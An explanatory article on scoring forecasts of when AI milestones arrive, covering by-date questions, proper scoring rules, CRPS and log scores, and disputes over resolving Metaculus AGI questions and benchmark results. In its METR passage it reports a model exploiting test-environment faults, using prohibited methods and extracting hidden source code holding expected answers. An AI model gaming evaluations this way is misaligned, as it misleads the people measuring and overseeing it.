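# Scoring Forecasts of When AI Milestones Will Arrive

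## What it means to forecast the date of an AI milestone

An AI milestone is a defined achievement of an artificial intelligence system, and a milestone forecast is a prediction about when that achievement will first occur. Some milestones are narrow, such as a score above 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Others are very broad, and the usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Academics survey researchers about when milestones will occur, forecasting websites collect estimates from the public, and analysts build models that extrapolate from trends in computing power.

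Much of the disagreement about AGI is over when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, sort opinion into a few camps, whose views imply dates from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it.) People at both ends of that range can say that AGI is coming. Comparing their forecasts requires dates, probabilities and a rule for scoring them against what happens.

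### Claims with and without a deadline

The forecast "AGI will happen by the end of 2028" can be judged true or false on 1 January 2029, provided people can agree on what counts as AGI. The forecast "AGI will happen" has no such deadline. AGI's arrival would confirm it, but unless someone proves that AGI is impossible, no number of years without AGI would refute it, because AGI could still arrive later.

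Forecasts of whether a milestone will ever happen can't be scored usefully, because a question with no deadline can only settle as Yes. Suppose a website asked "Will AGI ever happen?" and scored its users once the question settled. A user who privately put the chance at 60% would get the best score by reporting 100%. Everyone who reported 100% would get the same perfect score, whether they had expected AGI within two years or two centuries.

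An undated forecast contradicts anyone who thinks the milestone is unreachable, but it gives an evaluator almost nothing to check. Past predictions about AI are similarly hard to evaluate because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people mostly made them informally, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. The simplest fix is a by-date question, which asks whether the milestone will arrive by a stated deadline.

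### Event times and their probabilities

The event time, T, is the date on which the milestone first occurs, counted here in years from the day of the forecast. Nobody knows T in advance, so a complete forecast is a predictive distribution, F, which spreads probability over all possible values of T. F(t) is the probability that the milestone occurs within t years. It never decreases as t increases, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035.

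F need not rise to 100%, because the milestone may never arrive. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026, Australian Bureau of Meteorology) allows for this by letting T be infinite and giving that outcome its own probability, P(T = ∞). Saying that the milestone will happen is a claim only about this probability and does not specify the shape of F.

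The median, the figure people usually quote, is the date at which F reaches 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2035 thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by 2035, but may consider another year much more probable than 2035 itself. If the forecaster gives "never" more than a 50% chance, there is no median. The average is infinite if "never" has any chance at all.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. It differs from the chance, as judged today, that the event happens in a particular year. For example, someone might think AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2040 because it will probably have arrived earlier, but very likely to arrive that year if it has not. Their hazard rate for 2040 is then high, even though the probability they give to arrival in 2040 is low.

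### Early and Late

Take two invented forecasters, Early and Late. Each believes that the hazard rate is constant, so that every year without the milestone leaves the next year looking the same as the last. Early's median is 3 years and Late's is 10. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that the milestone is still to come halves with every median's worth of waiting, much as a radioactive sample decays by half-lives. If m is the median, then

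F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

For Early and a deadline of four years, 2^(−4/3) is about 0.397, which leaves a probability of 0.603 that the milestone has arrived.

| Deadline | Early (median 3 years) | Late (median 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 years | 60.3% | 24.2% |
| 10 years | 90.1% | 50.0% |

The first row also gives the chance that the milestone arrives in any year that begins without it, which is about one in five for Early and one in fifteen for Late. (As continuous rates, ln 2 divided by m, these are 0.231 and 0.069 per year.) Both distributions are wide. Early gives a 10% chance of arrival within five and a half months and a 10% chance of arrival after ten years, while for Late the corresponding times are about 1.5 and 33 years. In both distributions the coming year is the most likely single year for arrival, although for Late, whose median is ten years away, it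 is only slightly more likely than the year after.

Early and Late both put the probability of "never" at zero, so a question without a deadline could not tell them apart. A question with a deadline can, though some deadlines separate them much better than others. The gap between their probabilities is 14 percentage points at one year, peaks at about 42 near seven and a half years, and is 40 at ten. By forty years it has narrowed to about 6, with Early at 99.99% and Late at 94%.

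Suppose Late gave a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives and spread the remaining 80% over time in the same proportions as before. The probability of arrival within ten years would drop from 50% to 40%, and the median would move from ten years to about 14. The median conditional on the milestone arriving would still be ten years.

A constant hazard rate is a simplification. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up would use a rising rate, and someone who thinks current methods will either reach the milestone soon or stall would use a falling one. A constant rate also means that if three years pass without the milestone, Early's median is again three years away. This follows from what Early believed at the start, though it can sound like evasion.

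### One date question, many by-date questions

A forecaster answers a by-date question with a single point on F. For example, the answer to "Will the milestone arrive within four years?" is F(4). Answering a date question requires the whole of F, which is equivalent to answering a by-date question for every possible deadline.

Real ladders have only a few rungs, so they fix F at only a few points. Subtracting the probability at one rung from the probability at the next gives the probability of arrival between them. In the table above, Early gives 20.6% to the first year, 39.7% to the next three, 29.8% to the six after that and 9.9% to anything later. Late gives 6.7%, 17.5%, 25.8% and 50% to the same intervals. The ladder doesn't specify how the probability is spread within an interval. It does show inconsistent answers that can be missed when the questions are asked separately. The probability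 must never fall as the deadline moves later, so a person who gives 30% to arrival by 2028 and 25% to arrival by 2030 has made an error, regardless of when the milestone arrives.

The date a milestone arrives determines the answer to every question about whether it will arrive by a given deadline. If it arrives after two and a half years, the one-year question resolves No and the four-year and ten-year questions resolve Yes. Adding a hundred more deadlines would produce a hundred more resolved questions, all determined by the same event. Until the milestone arrives, questions whose deadlines have passed resolve No and the rest stay open. Statisticians call this partial knowledge right-censoring.

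### Calibration and sharpness

A set of probabilities should be calibrated and sharp. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as calibrated if events declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many milestones a 20% chance of arriving by its deadline, about a fifth of them should do so. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) stresses that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so one can measure it on the day of the forecast, whereas measuring calibration requires outcomes. It recommends choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

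A simulation by Taggart and colleagues shows why calibration alone is not enough. They generated failure times, averaging six months, for 10,000 products from an imaginary assembly line, and gave several forecasters different amounts of information. One knew only the overall spread of failure times and issued the same distribution for every product. Those forecasts were calibrated but useless for telling which product would fail first. A second forecaster knew most of what determined each product's lifetime and issued much narrower distributions, which were also calibrated. A third had the same information as the second but assumed that the part still unknown would run out twice as fast as it did. Her distributions were the narrowest of the three but systematically too early.

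Early is sharper than Late, but this doesn't show that Early is right. Their milestone also can't show whether either is calibrated, because calibration is measured by how often events happen over many forecasts, and this is a single event. Flood forecasting provides more data, and Taggart and colleagues also compared two real river forecasting systems over 665 separate issue times. People who judge AI forecasters usually have to rely on the forecasters' records on other questions, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-range, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-range, fuzzy ones.

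### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, encourages them to exaggerate their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from one of the larger forecasting websites, uses this rule to show what can go wrong. If a forecaster believes that a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by its deadline and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports 99% instead, it rises to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79.

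A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the two most familiar examples to the early 1950s. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. For the forecaster who believes 80%, the expected scores are as follows.

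| Stated probability | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.620 | 0.170 | −0.526 |
| 80% | 0.680 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.740 | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.794 | 0.196 | −0.929 |

Under both proper scores, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and a worse one by reporting anything higher or lower. This holds for any belief, not just 80%. For a belief p and a report q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty and is the same for every report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

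The two scores treat extreme forecasts differently. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. According to Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Some sources define the Brier score differently. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question, and they reverse the sign.

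A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but not on every question. If the true chance of Yes is 80%, a forecaster who said 99% will still outscore one who said 80% four times in five. That is why Metaculus calls scores on individual questions "not very informative". Even the average reward for honesty fails if only one of the possible outcomes can ever trigger a score. Asking whether AGI will ever happen has this problem, because the question can be scored only if AGI arrives.

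The ladder of deadlines extends the argument from single deadlines to whole distributions. If honesty gives the best expected Brier score at each deadline, it also gives the best expected total over all of them. That total is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A bad rule for whole distributions can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. When Taggart and colleagues scored their simulated forecasters with a version of the naive rule, the third forecaster, whose distributions were narrow and systematically early, beat the second, whose distributions were correct. Under the CRPS and the log score, the second came first.

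## Deciding whether and when a milestone was reached

To score a forecast of an AI milestone, someone must first decide whether the milestone was reached, and when. If that decision is wrong or arbitrary, the score will be too. The question writer should therefore specify in advance what a system must do, what evidence will count, who will decide, and which date to record.

A laboratory might reach a milestone in March, announce it in June and wait until September for outsiders to verify it, so a question needs a rule for which date counts. When a question asks for an event's date, Metaculus uses the day the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence arrives later. If the criteria specify only a month, the default is the middle of that month. Question writers can choose a different rule, and the two best-known Metaculus questions about AGI use the date of a public description.

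### The Metaculus questions on general AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets out its criteria in full. A second question has harder tasks, and Manifold, a play-money betting site, reproduces it as *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

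| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what ambiguous words refer to | Average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
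| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with a single answer to each |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people |

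Both questions also require a single unified system, so a developer can't claim the milestone by bundling four specialised programs together. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem.

The milestone can't be reached before all four tasks have been achieved. Suppose a forecaster gives each task an 80% chance of being achieved by 2030 and treats the tasks as independent. The chance that all four are achieved by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice, progress on one task usually comes with progress on the others, which raises the joint probability, but never above the probability of the least likely task.

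The unified clause can delay resolution even when AI systems have done most of the tasks. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, that language models had met three of the four weaker criteria by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he is right about each model, a single system still has to meet all four criteria, including the Atari game, which he listed as outstanding.

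A Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, is also awkward to arrange. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the weaker question's criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Someone has to organise the test, recruit judges and enter a suitable system. In the comments on another Manifold market about AGI, one trader asked whether any committee runs such tests regularly. Another expected a delay of years because developers keep their leading models from appearing human. The stronger question makes this somewhat easier because one demonstration is enough, but Metaculus administrators must judge the test to be well designed.

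The other criteria of the weaker question are also difficult to apply. Outsiders usually can't check how many SAT exams were in a model's training data, so even a perfect score might not show that the criterion was met. People could disagree about which version of the Winograd challenge counts as "robust". *Montezuma's Revenge* is easier to judge, but a system might have the ability to explore all 24 rooms for months before anyone tests it and publishes the result.

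The stronger question requires someone to connect a general AI system to a robot and give it a model car to build. Equivalent tasks also count, which makes a demonstration more likely, but judges must decide which tasks qualify.

The MMLU criterion appears to have changed while the question was open. Manifold's copy includes the 75% minimum for every subject, but Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of 26 February 2026, shows only the 90% average. Without the minimum, a system can score very poorly in one subject and still qualify, so forecasters who answered under the two texts were forecasting slightly different events. Manifold's market is also meant to follow the Metaculus criteria, so it is unclear which text would apply if a system met the average but not the minimum. Metaculus says that clarifying an open question can harm some forecasters' scores,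 and that clarifications are usually most appropriate soon after a question opens.

A different problem with APPS is that researchers may stop reporting results on it before a question about it resolves. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A 2022 Metaculus question covered only results up to 2025 on the easier, introductory APPS problems, and was due to resolve at the end of that year. The AGI question depends on the same ageing benchmark and may need new results much later.

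Some of the evidence rules could make the questions resolve earlier. Both can be resolved by a direct demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. A company with a commercial interest in claiming AGI could therefore trigger resolution without demonstrating every task, if the people ruling on the question found its statement credible. For the weaker question, the author and two AI experts whom the author chooses settle disputes by majority vote. For the stronger one, a vote by such a committee is enough on its own to resolve the question.

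The event time for both questions is the first date on which someone publicly describes the system and its capabilities, though the ruling can come much later. Suppose a company releases a model in March, describing its abilities only in general terms, and an outside group shows in September that the model can finish the last task. Judges could defend either date.

### When one system has several scores

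Even questions about a single benchmark score can be hard to settle, because in 2026 the same model could get very different scores under different test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an AI system must work out for itself. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can carry from one step to the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

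| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. With both harnesses at high effort, the gap is 45 percentage points. A question about the first ARC-AGI-3 score above 90% would resolve on 3 September if any result published by ARC Prize counted. If only results from the Standard harness counted, the question would remain open after Astra's result.

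Which harness is fairer depends on what the forecast was about. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the official harness understated the performance of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations let it finish a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. A forecaster interested in what people can get out of a model might prefer a harness with those settings, but a common, minimal harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize says the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their results separately.

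News reports can miss this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. A question that accepted any credible press report could have resolved on the wrong number.

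The evaluation organisation METR (2026) also got incompatible results when it calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. During the test, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

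| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A question about whether any model would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of June 2026 would resolve No under the first row and Yes under the other two. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a question that specified that method and the central estimate would have a clear answer. The answer still wouldn't be very informative, because the confidence interval includes 24 hours and METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

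Benchmarks sometimes contain errors. In 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, and an OpenAI audit found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. People had already made forecasts about both. Suppose a test of 50 problems has the wrong answer on file for ten of them. A model that solves every problem correctly scores only 80%, so the date of the first score above 90% depends on when somebody corrects the answers as well as on progress in AI. An older model might pass when rerun after the correction, so the forecasting question needs a rule for whether the milestone dates from the model's release or from the new run.

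Metaculus normally tries to replace an obsolete or inadequate source with one that serves the same function, unless the question rules this out. A corrected benchmark may be a reasonable replacement, but it can make a fixed threshold easier or harder to reach. Leaked test problems inflate scores, since a model can do well on problems it saw in training. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented such contamination across widely used tests.

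### Ways to settle a dispute

Precise wording prevents some disputes, but a precisely worded question can still miss its purpose. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews a prediction about AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the agents could write up the work themselves. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

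Named judges can take a question's purpose into account. For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more people with authority to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. *Long list of AI questions* relies on such councils for quantities that are hard to measure, including the average improvement in efficiency across several benchmarks. However, forecasters must then predict the judges' opinions as well as the event. Using judges also takes time and money, and the original judges may be unavailable when a question needs a ruling.

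Judges with a stake in the outcome are easier to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had publicly disagreed about the odds, and Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves Yes if either of them acknowledges success. The same page includes a complaint about the formal challenge behind the question, which required developers to release their system publicly before the contest. A system capable of winning gold could still fail that condition.

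Another approach is to ask several questions with different criteria. Two questions about ARC-AGI-3, one for each harness, would give two clear answers, whereas people would argue over how to resolve a single vague question. This takes more of the forecasters' time, and the answers can't count as independent successes if the same model determines both. If the criteria are combined into one question, the question writer must still choose between requiring any one of them, so that the question resolves when the easiest is met, and requiring all of them, so that it resolves only when the hardest is met.

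Administrators can also leave a question unscored, in which case years of forecasts may produce no evidence about who was right. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when it can't establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't provide for them. Annulment could also bias a track record. People rarely dispute whether a model that scores 5% on a benchmark has passed 90%, but they can easily disagree about a model that passes under one set-up and fails under another. If administrators annul many such disputed cases, the record will lose milestones that had arguably arrived and keep those that clearly had not, which would favour forecasters who expect slow progress.

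A question is worse if it can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled, because then, like the question of whether AGI will ever happen, it can't realistically resolve No.

Resolving a question to a probability keeps some of the information that annulling it would discard. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* provides for this if no decisive result appears, based on the market author's own belief about whether AI could have done it. For a Brier score, one can calculate the Yes and No scores and weight them by the final probability. If judges resolve a four-year question at 50%, Early, who gave 60.3%, gets 0.261, and Late, who gave 24.2%, gets 0.317. Early does better because 60.3% is closer to 50%, even though nobody has established that the milestone arrived. The best strategy is to report the probability one expects the judge to choose, so the rule works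 well only if the judge is well informed and impartial.

### How much a disputed date changes the score

A small dispute about timing can reverse the result of a by-date question. Suppose a system reaches a milestone 3.9 years after Early and Late make their forecasts, and outsiders verify it at 4.1 years. A question with a four-year deadline resolves Yes if the achievement date counts and No if the verification date counts.

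| Score (lower is better) | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, achievement date counts | 0.157 | 0.574 |
| Brier score, verification date counts | 0.364 | 0.059 |
| CRPS, achievement date counts | 0.92 | 4.28 |
| CRPS, verification date counts | 0.96 | 4.18 |

Whether Early or Late wins the by-date question depends on the ruling, but Early is far ahead on the date question either way. The CRPS covers every possible deadline, and the choice between 3.9 and 4.1 years affects only the deadlines between them, so it can change the score by at most 0.2.

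A date question gives much less protection when the dispute is about whether the achievement counts at all. Suppose judges reject a system that appeared after four years, and the next candidate arrives after ten. Early's CRPS worsens from 0.94 to 4.37, while Late's improves from 4.23 to 2.79, so Late wins. For a question about the first ARC-AGI-3 score above 90%, the choice of harness would barely affect a date score if another result passed 90% on the Standard harness within a few weeks, but a gap of several years could change which forecaster came out ahead.

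## Scoring a date forecast after the event

Once judges have settled when a milestone occurred, an evaluator can compare each forecaster's whole predictive distribution with that date. Suppose the milestone arrives four years after Early and Late made their forecasts. Early's median was three years and Late's was ten, so Early looks better, though how much better depends on the scoring rule.

### Two simple rules that fail

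The closest-median rule, which ranks forecasters by how far their medians were from the actual date, doesn't account for how sure each forecaster was. Under this rule, Early, who missed by one year, beats Late, who missed by six. But Early ties with a third invented forecaster, Narrow, whose median is also three years and whose distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 years. Narrow puts 90% of the probability between 2.5 and 3.5 years, and gives the milestone about a 1 in 2,300 chance of taking longer than four years, while Early gave that a 39.7% chance.

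The rule also encourages forecasters to misreport. For example, Early might know that Late will report ten years. If Early honestly reports three years, Early wins if the milestone arrives within 6.5 years, which Early considers 78% likely. Reporting 9.9 years instead would raise Early's estimated chance of winning to 90%, because Early would then win if the milestone arrived within 9.95 years.

Penalising each forecaster by the size of the error, instead of naming a winner, removes that incentive. Forecasters then do best by reporting the true median, but the rule still ignores the rest of the distribution. It also works only for medians. When Taggart and colleagues scored the medians of simulated forecasters this way, the correct forecaster had an average error of 0.69 months and the systematically early one 0.75. When they scored the means instead, the early forecaster had the smaller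 average error, 0.71 months compared with 0.73.

A rule that uses the whole distribution could pay forecasters in proportion to the probability density they gave to the actual date. The density, written f, is the slope of F, or the probability per year around a given date. This is the date version of the naive rule, and it also rewards exaggerated confidence. A forecaster who shares Early's beliefs and reports them honestly expects a payment of about 0.116. If she instead claims that the milestone will certainly arrive within the next month, she expects about 0.229, even though she gives that only a 2% chance. Putting all the probability in one month raises the density there to 12 per year, and the occasional large payment more than makes up for usually receiving nothing.

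*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a standard fix, which is to double the original score and subtract the integral of the squared density, which is large for concentrated forecasts. The honest report's expected score is still 0.116, but the one-month report's falls to about −11.5.

### The log density score

Taking the logarithm of the density also makes the rule proper. If the milestone arrives at time t, the score is

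log score = ln f(t).

The forecaster who bets everything on next month now scores minus infinity whenever the milestone takes longer, which she thinks is 98% likely.

Early and Late have constant hazard rates, so their densities follow f(t) = (ln 2 / m) × 2^(−t/m), where m is the median. At year four the density is 0.0917 per year for Early and 0.0525 for Late, which gives log scores of −2.39 and −2.95. Neither score means much without another to compare it with. A density can be greater than 1, so a log score can be positive, and Narrow would have scored +0.29 if the milestone had arrived at exactly three years.

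The difference between the scores is easier to interpret. Early's lead of 0.56 means that Early gave a short period around year four about 1.75 times as much probability as Late did (the likelihood ratio, e^0.557). Du uses logarithms to base 2, so a lead of one unit, or bit, means twice the probability. Early's lead is 0.8 bits. Du also describes a betting interpretation, in which gamblers spread all their money across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. If Early and Late bet this way at the same odds, with equal starting money and very short betting periods, Early would finish with about 1.75 times as much money as Late.

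### The CRPS as a Brier score for every deadline

Calculating the CRPS starts with a series of by-date questions. Suppose Early and Late each give a probability that the milestone will arrive within one year, within two years, and so on without end. The first three questions resolve No and all the others resolve Yes. For a deadline s before the event, the Brier score is F(s)², because the forecaster gave probability F(s) to something that had not happened by then. For a deadline at or after the event, it is (1 − F(s))².

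| Deadline | Answer | Early's Brier score | Late's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No | 0.137 | 0.017 |
| 3 years | No | 0.250 | 0.035 |
| 6 years | Yes | 0.063 | 0.435 |
| 10 years | Yes | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 20 years | Yes | 0.000 | 0.063 |

Adding up the scores for every yearly deadline gives 0.86 for Early and 4.49 for Late. With monthly deadlines, each counting for a twelfth of a year, the totals are 0.93 and 4.25. As the gaps between deadlines shrink towards zero, the totals approach 0.94 and 4.23, and the sum becomes an integral:

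CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds, over all deadlines s from zero upwards.

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 1 if the deadline s falls on or after the event date t, and 0 otherwise. The result is in years because the integral multiplies each Brier score by a length of time.

Taggart and colleagues give a second formula, in which the CRPS is the average distance between the forecast dates and the actual date, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn independently from the forecast. This gives 3.11 − 2.16 years for Early and 11.44 − 7.21 years for Late. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the subtracted term is zero and the CRPS is the error in years.

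The CRPS is infinite if a forecaster gives any chance to the milestone never arriving. If Late gave "never" a 20% chance, the Brier score would stay above 0.04 at every deadline, however distant, so the total would grow without limit. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a last deadline in advance. The log score stays finite without one. If Late spread only 80% of the probability over finite dates, Late's log score would fall from −2.95 to −3.17.

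### Quantile and interval scores

Forecasters often report only a few percentiles, such as a date by which they think the milestone has a 90% chance of having arrived. The quantile score evaluates one such date, x, for a stated probability α:

- If the milestone arrives after x, the penalty is α × (t − x).
- If it arrives on or before x, the penalty is (1 − α) × (x − t).

For a 90% date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the milestone arrives after that date and 0.1 for each year it arrives before. Because the penalty per year is nine times as large when the milestone arrives after the date, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the date by which they think the milestone is 90% likely to have arrived. Early's 90% date was 9.97 years and Late's was 33.2, so their penalties are 0.60 and 2.92.

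The interval score adds the quantile scores for the two ends of a range. For an 80% interval with 10% of the probability on each side, it equals a tenth of the interval's width plus the distance by which the event falls outside the interval. It therefore rewards a narrow interval that contains the event. Gneiting and Raftery write that it "addresses width as well as coverage". Early's interval ran from 0.46 to 9.97 years and Late's from 1.52 to 33.2. Both contained the event, which happened in year four, but Early scores 0.95 and Late 3.17 because Late's interval was more than three times as wide.

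Neither score depends on how the forecaster spread probability between the reported dates. If the forecaster reports a date for every probability from 0 to 100%, the CRPS is twice the average quantile score.

### Why the margins look so different

Early beats Late on all these measures. Late's CRPS is four and a half times Early's, while the log scores look fairly close, mainly because Late has a long tail. Of Late's CRPS of 4.23, 4.14 comes from deadlines after year four, when the milestone had arrived but Late had still given a substantial chance that it would not have. The log score depends only on the density at year four, so it would be the same whether the rest of Late's probability was on year six or year sixty.

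A ratio of CRPS values also can't be compared with a ratio of log scores, because the ratio of log scores depends on the units. If time is measured in months instead of years, both densities are a twelfth as large, so the log scores fall to −4.87 and −5.43. Their difference is still 0.56, but their ratio has changed. The CRPS values become 11.3 and 50.7 months, and their ratio stays the same.

A forecaster can get a high CRPS without being surprised. Even if Late's beliefs were exactly right, Late's average CRPS would be 7.21 years, so 4.23 is better than Late should have expected. Early's expected average was 2.16 years. Even ideal forecasters score worse on dates that are harder to predict, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations.

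The choice of time scale can matter more than the choice of units. Some people think about AI timelines in proportions, so the difference between one year and two matters as much to them as the difference between ten and twenty. They might measure time in log-years, replacing the number of years until an event with its natural logarithm. For an event at year four, switching to log-years multiplies both densities by four and raises both log scores by 1.39, which leaves the difference unchanged. The CRPS changes much more, because later deadlines get less weight. Early's CRPS becomes 0.30 and Late's becomes 0.53, so Late's is only 1.7 times as large.

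If the milestone had arrived at year seven, changing the scale would have changed the winner.

| Event at year seven | Early | Late | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, years | −3.08 | −3.15 | Early |
| Log score, log-years | −1.14 | −1.21 | Early |
| CRPS, years | 2.23 | 3.12 | Early |
| CRPS, log-years | 0.53 | 0.32 | Late |

Du found the same problem with wind forecasts. The CRPS ranking of two forecasts reversed at a wind speed of 11.5 when Du scored them on speed, but at about 11.9 when Du scored them on power, which grows with the cube of speed. The forecasts contained the same information in both cases. Anyone who scores dates with the CRPS should therefore choose the scale before the milestone arrives.

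### How Metaculus scores dates

Metaculus bases its scores for date questions on the log density. It measures density relative to the question's range of dates, so a flat forecast across the whole range has a density of 1. It adds 0.01 to every density and caps the result at about 35. The added 0.01 sets a floor on how low a score can go. If the milestone had arrived at year five, Narrow's ordinary log score would have been about −22, but on a ten-year range the floor would limit it to about −4.6.

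If the milestone arrives outside the question's date range, Metaculus scores the total probability that the forecaster placed on that side of the range, as it would for a yes-or-no question about whether the date would fall there. On a question with a ten-year range, Early placed 9.9% beyond the upper end and Late placed 50%. Each forecaster's score would be the same whether the milestone took eleven years or forty.

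The Baseline score compares a forecaster with a flat forecast. For date and number questions, the formula in Metaculus's guide is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln(density) − ln(baseline)) / 2.

The baseline is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are open. The outcome can fall beyond an open end, so the flat forecast reserves a 5% probability for each one. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 so that these scores would average roughly the same as scores on yes-or-no questions.

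Suppose the question covers the next ten years and has an open upper end. If the event happens at year four, Early's Baseline score is about −2 and Late's is about −30, ignoring the small floor. With a twenty-year range, the same forecasts would score +33 and +5, because the flat forecast would spread its probability over twice as many years and be easier to beat. Early leads by 28 points in both cases.

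A negative Baseline score on one question is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast. Muehlbacher, a researcher who has analysed Metaculus's record, gives the example of rolling two dice. A perfect forecast of their total assigns totals from five to nine more probability than a flat forecast does, and the other totals less, so it beats the flat forecast on only two rolls in three.

The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus publishes limits of ±408 for date and number questions, which fit this formula only if the result is halved, since 100 × ln(35/0.01) is about 816. After halving, Early would get +28 and Late −28 if they were the only two participants. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, and the choice of range mostly cancels out. But a Peer score depends on who else took part,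 so the same forecast can get a positive score among novices and a negative one among experts.

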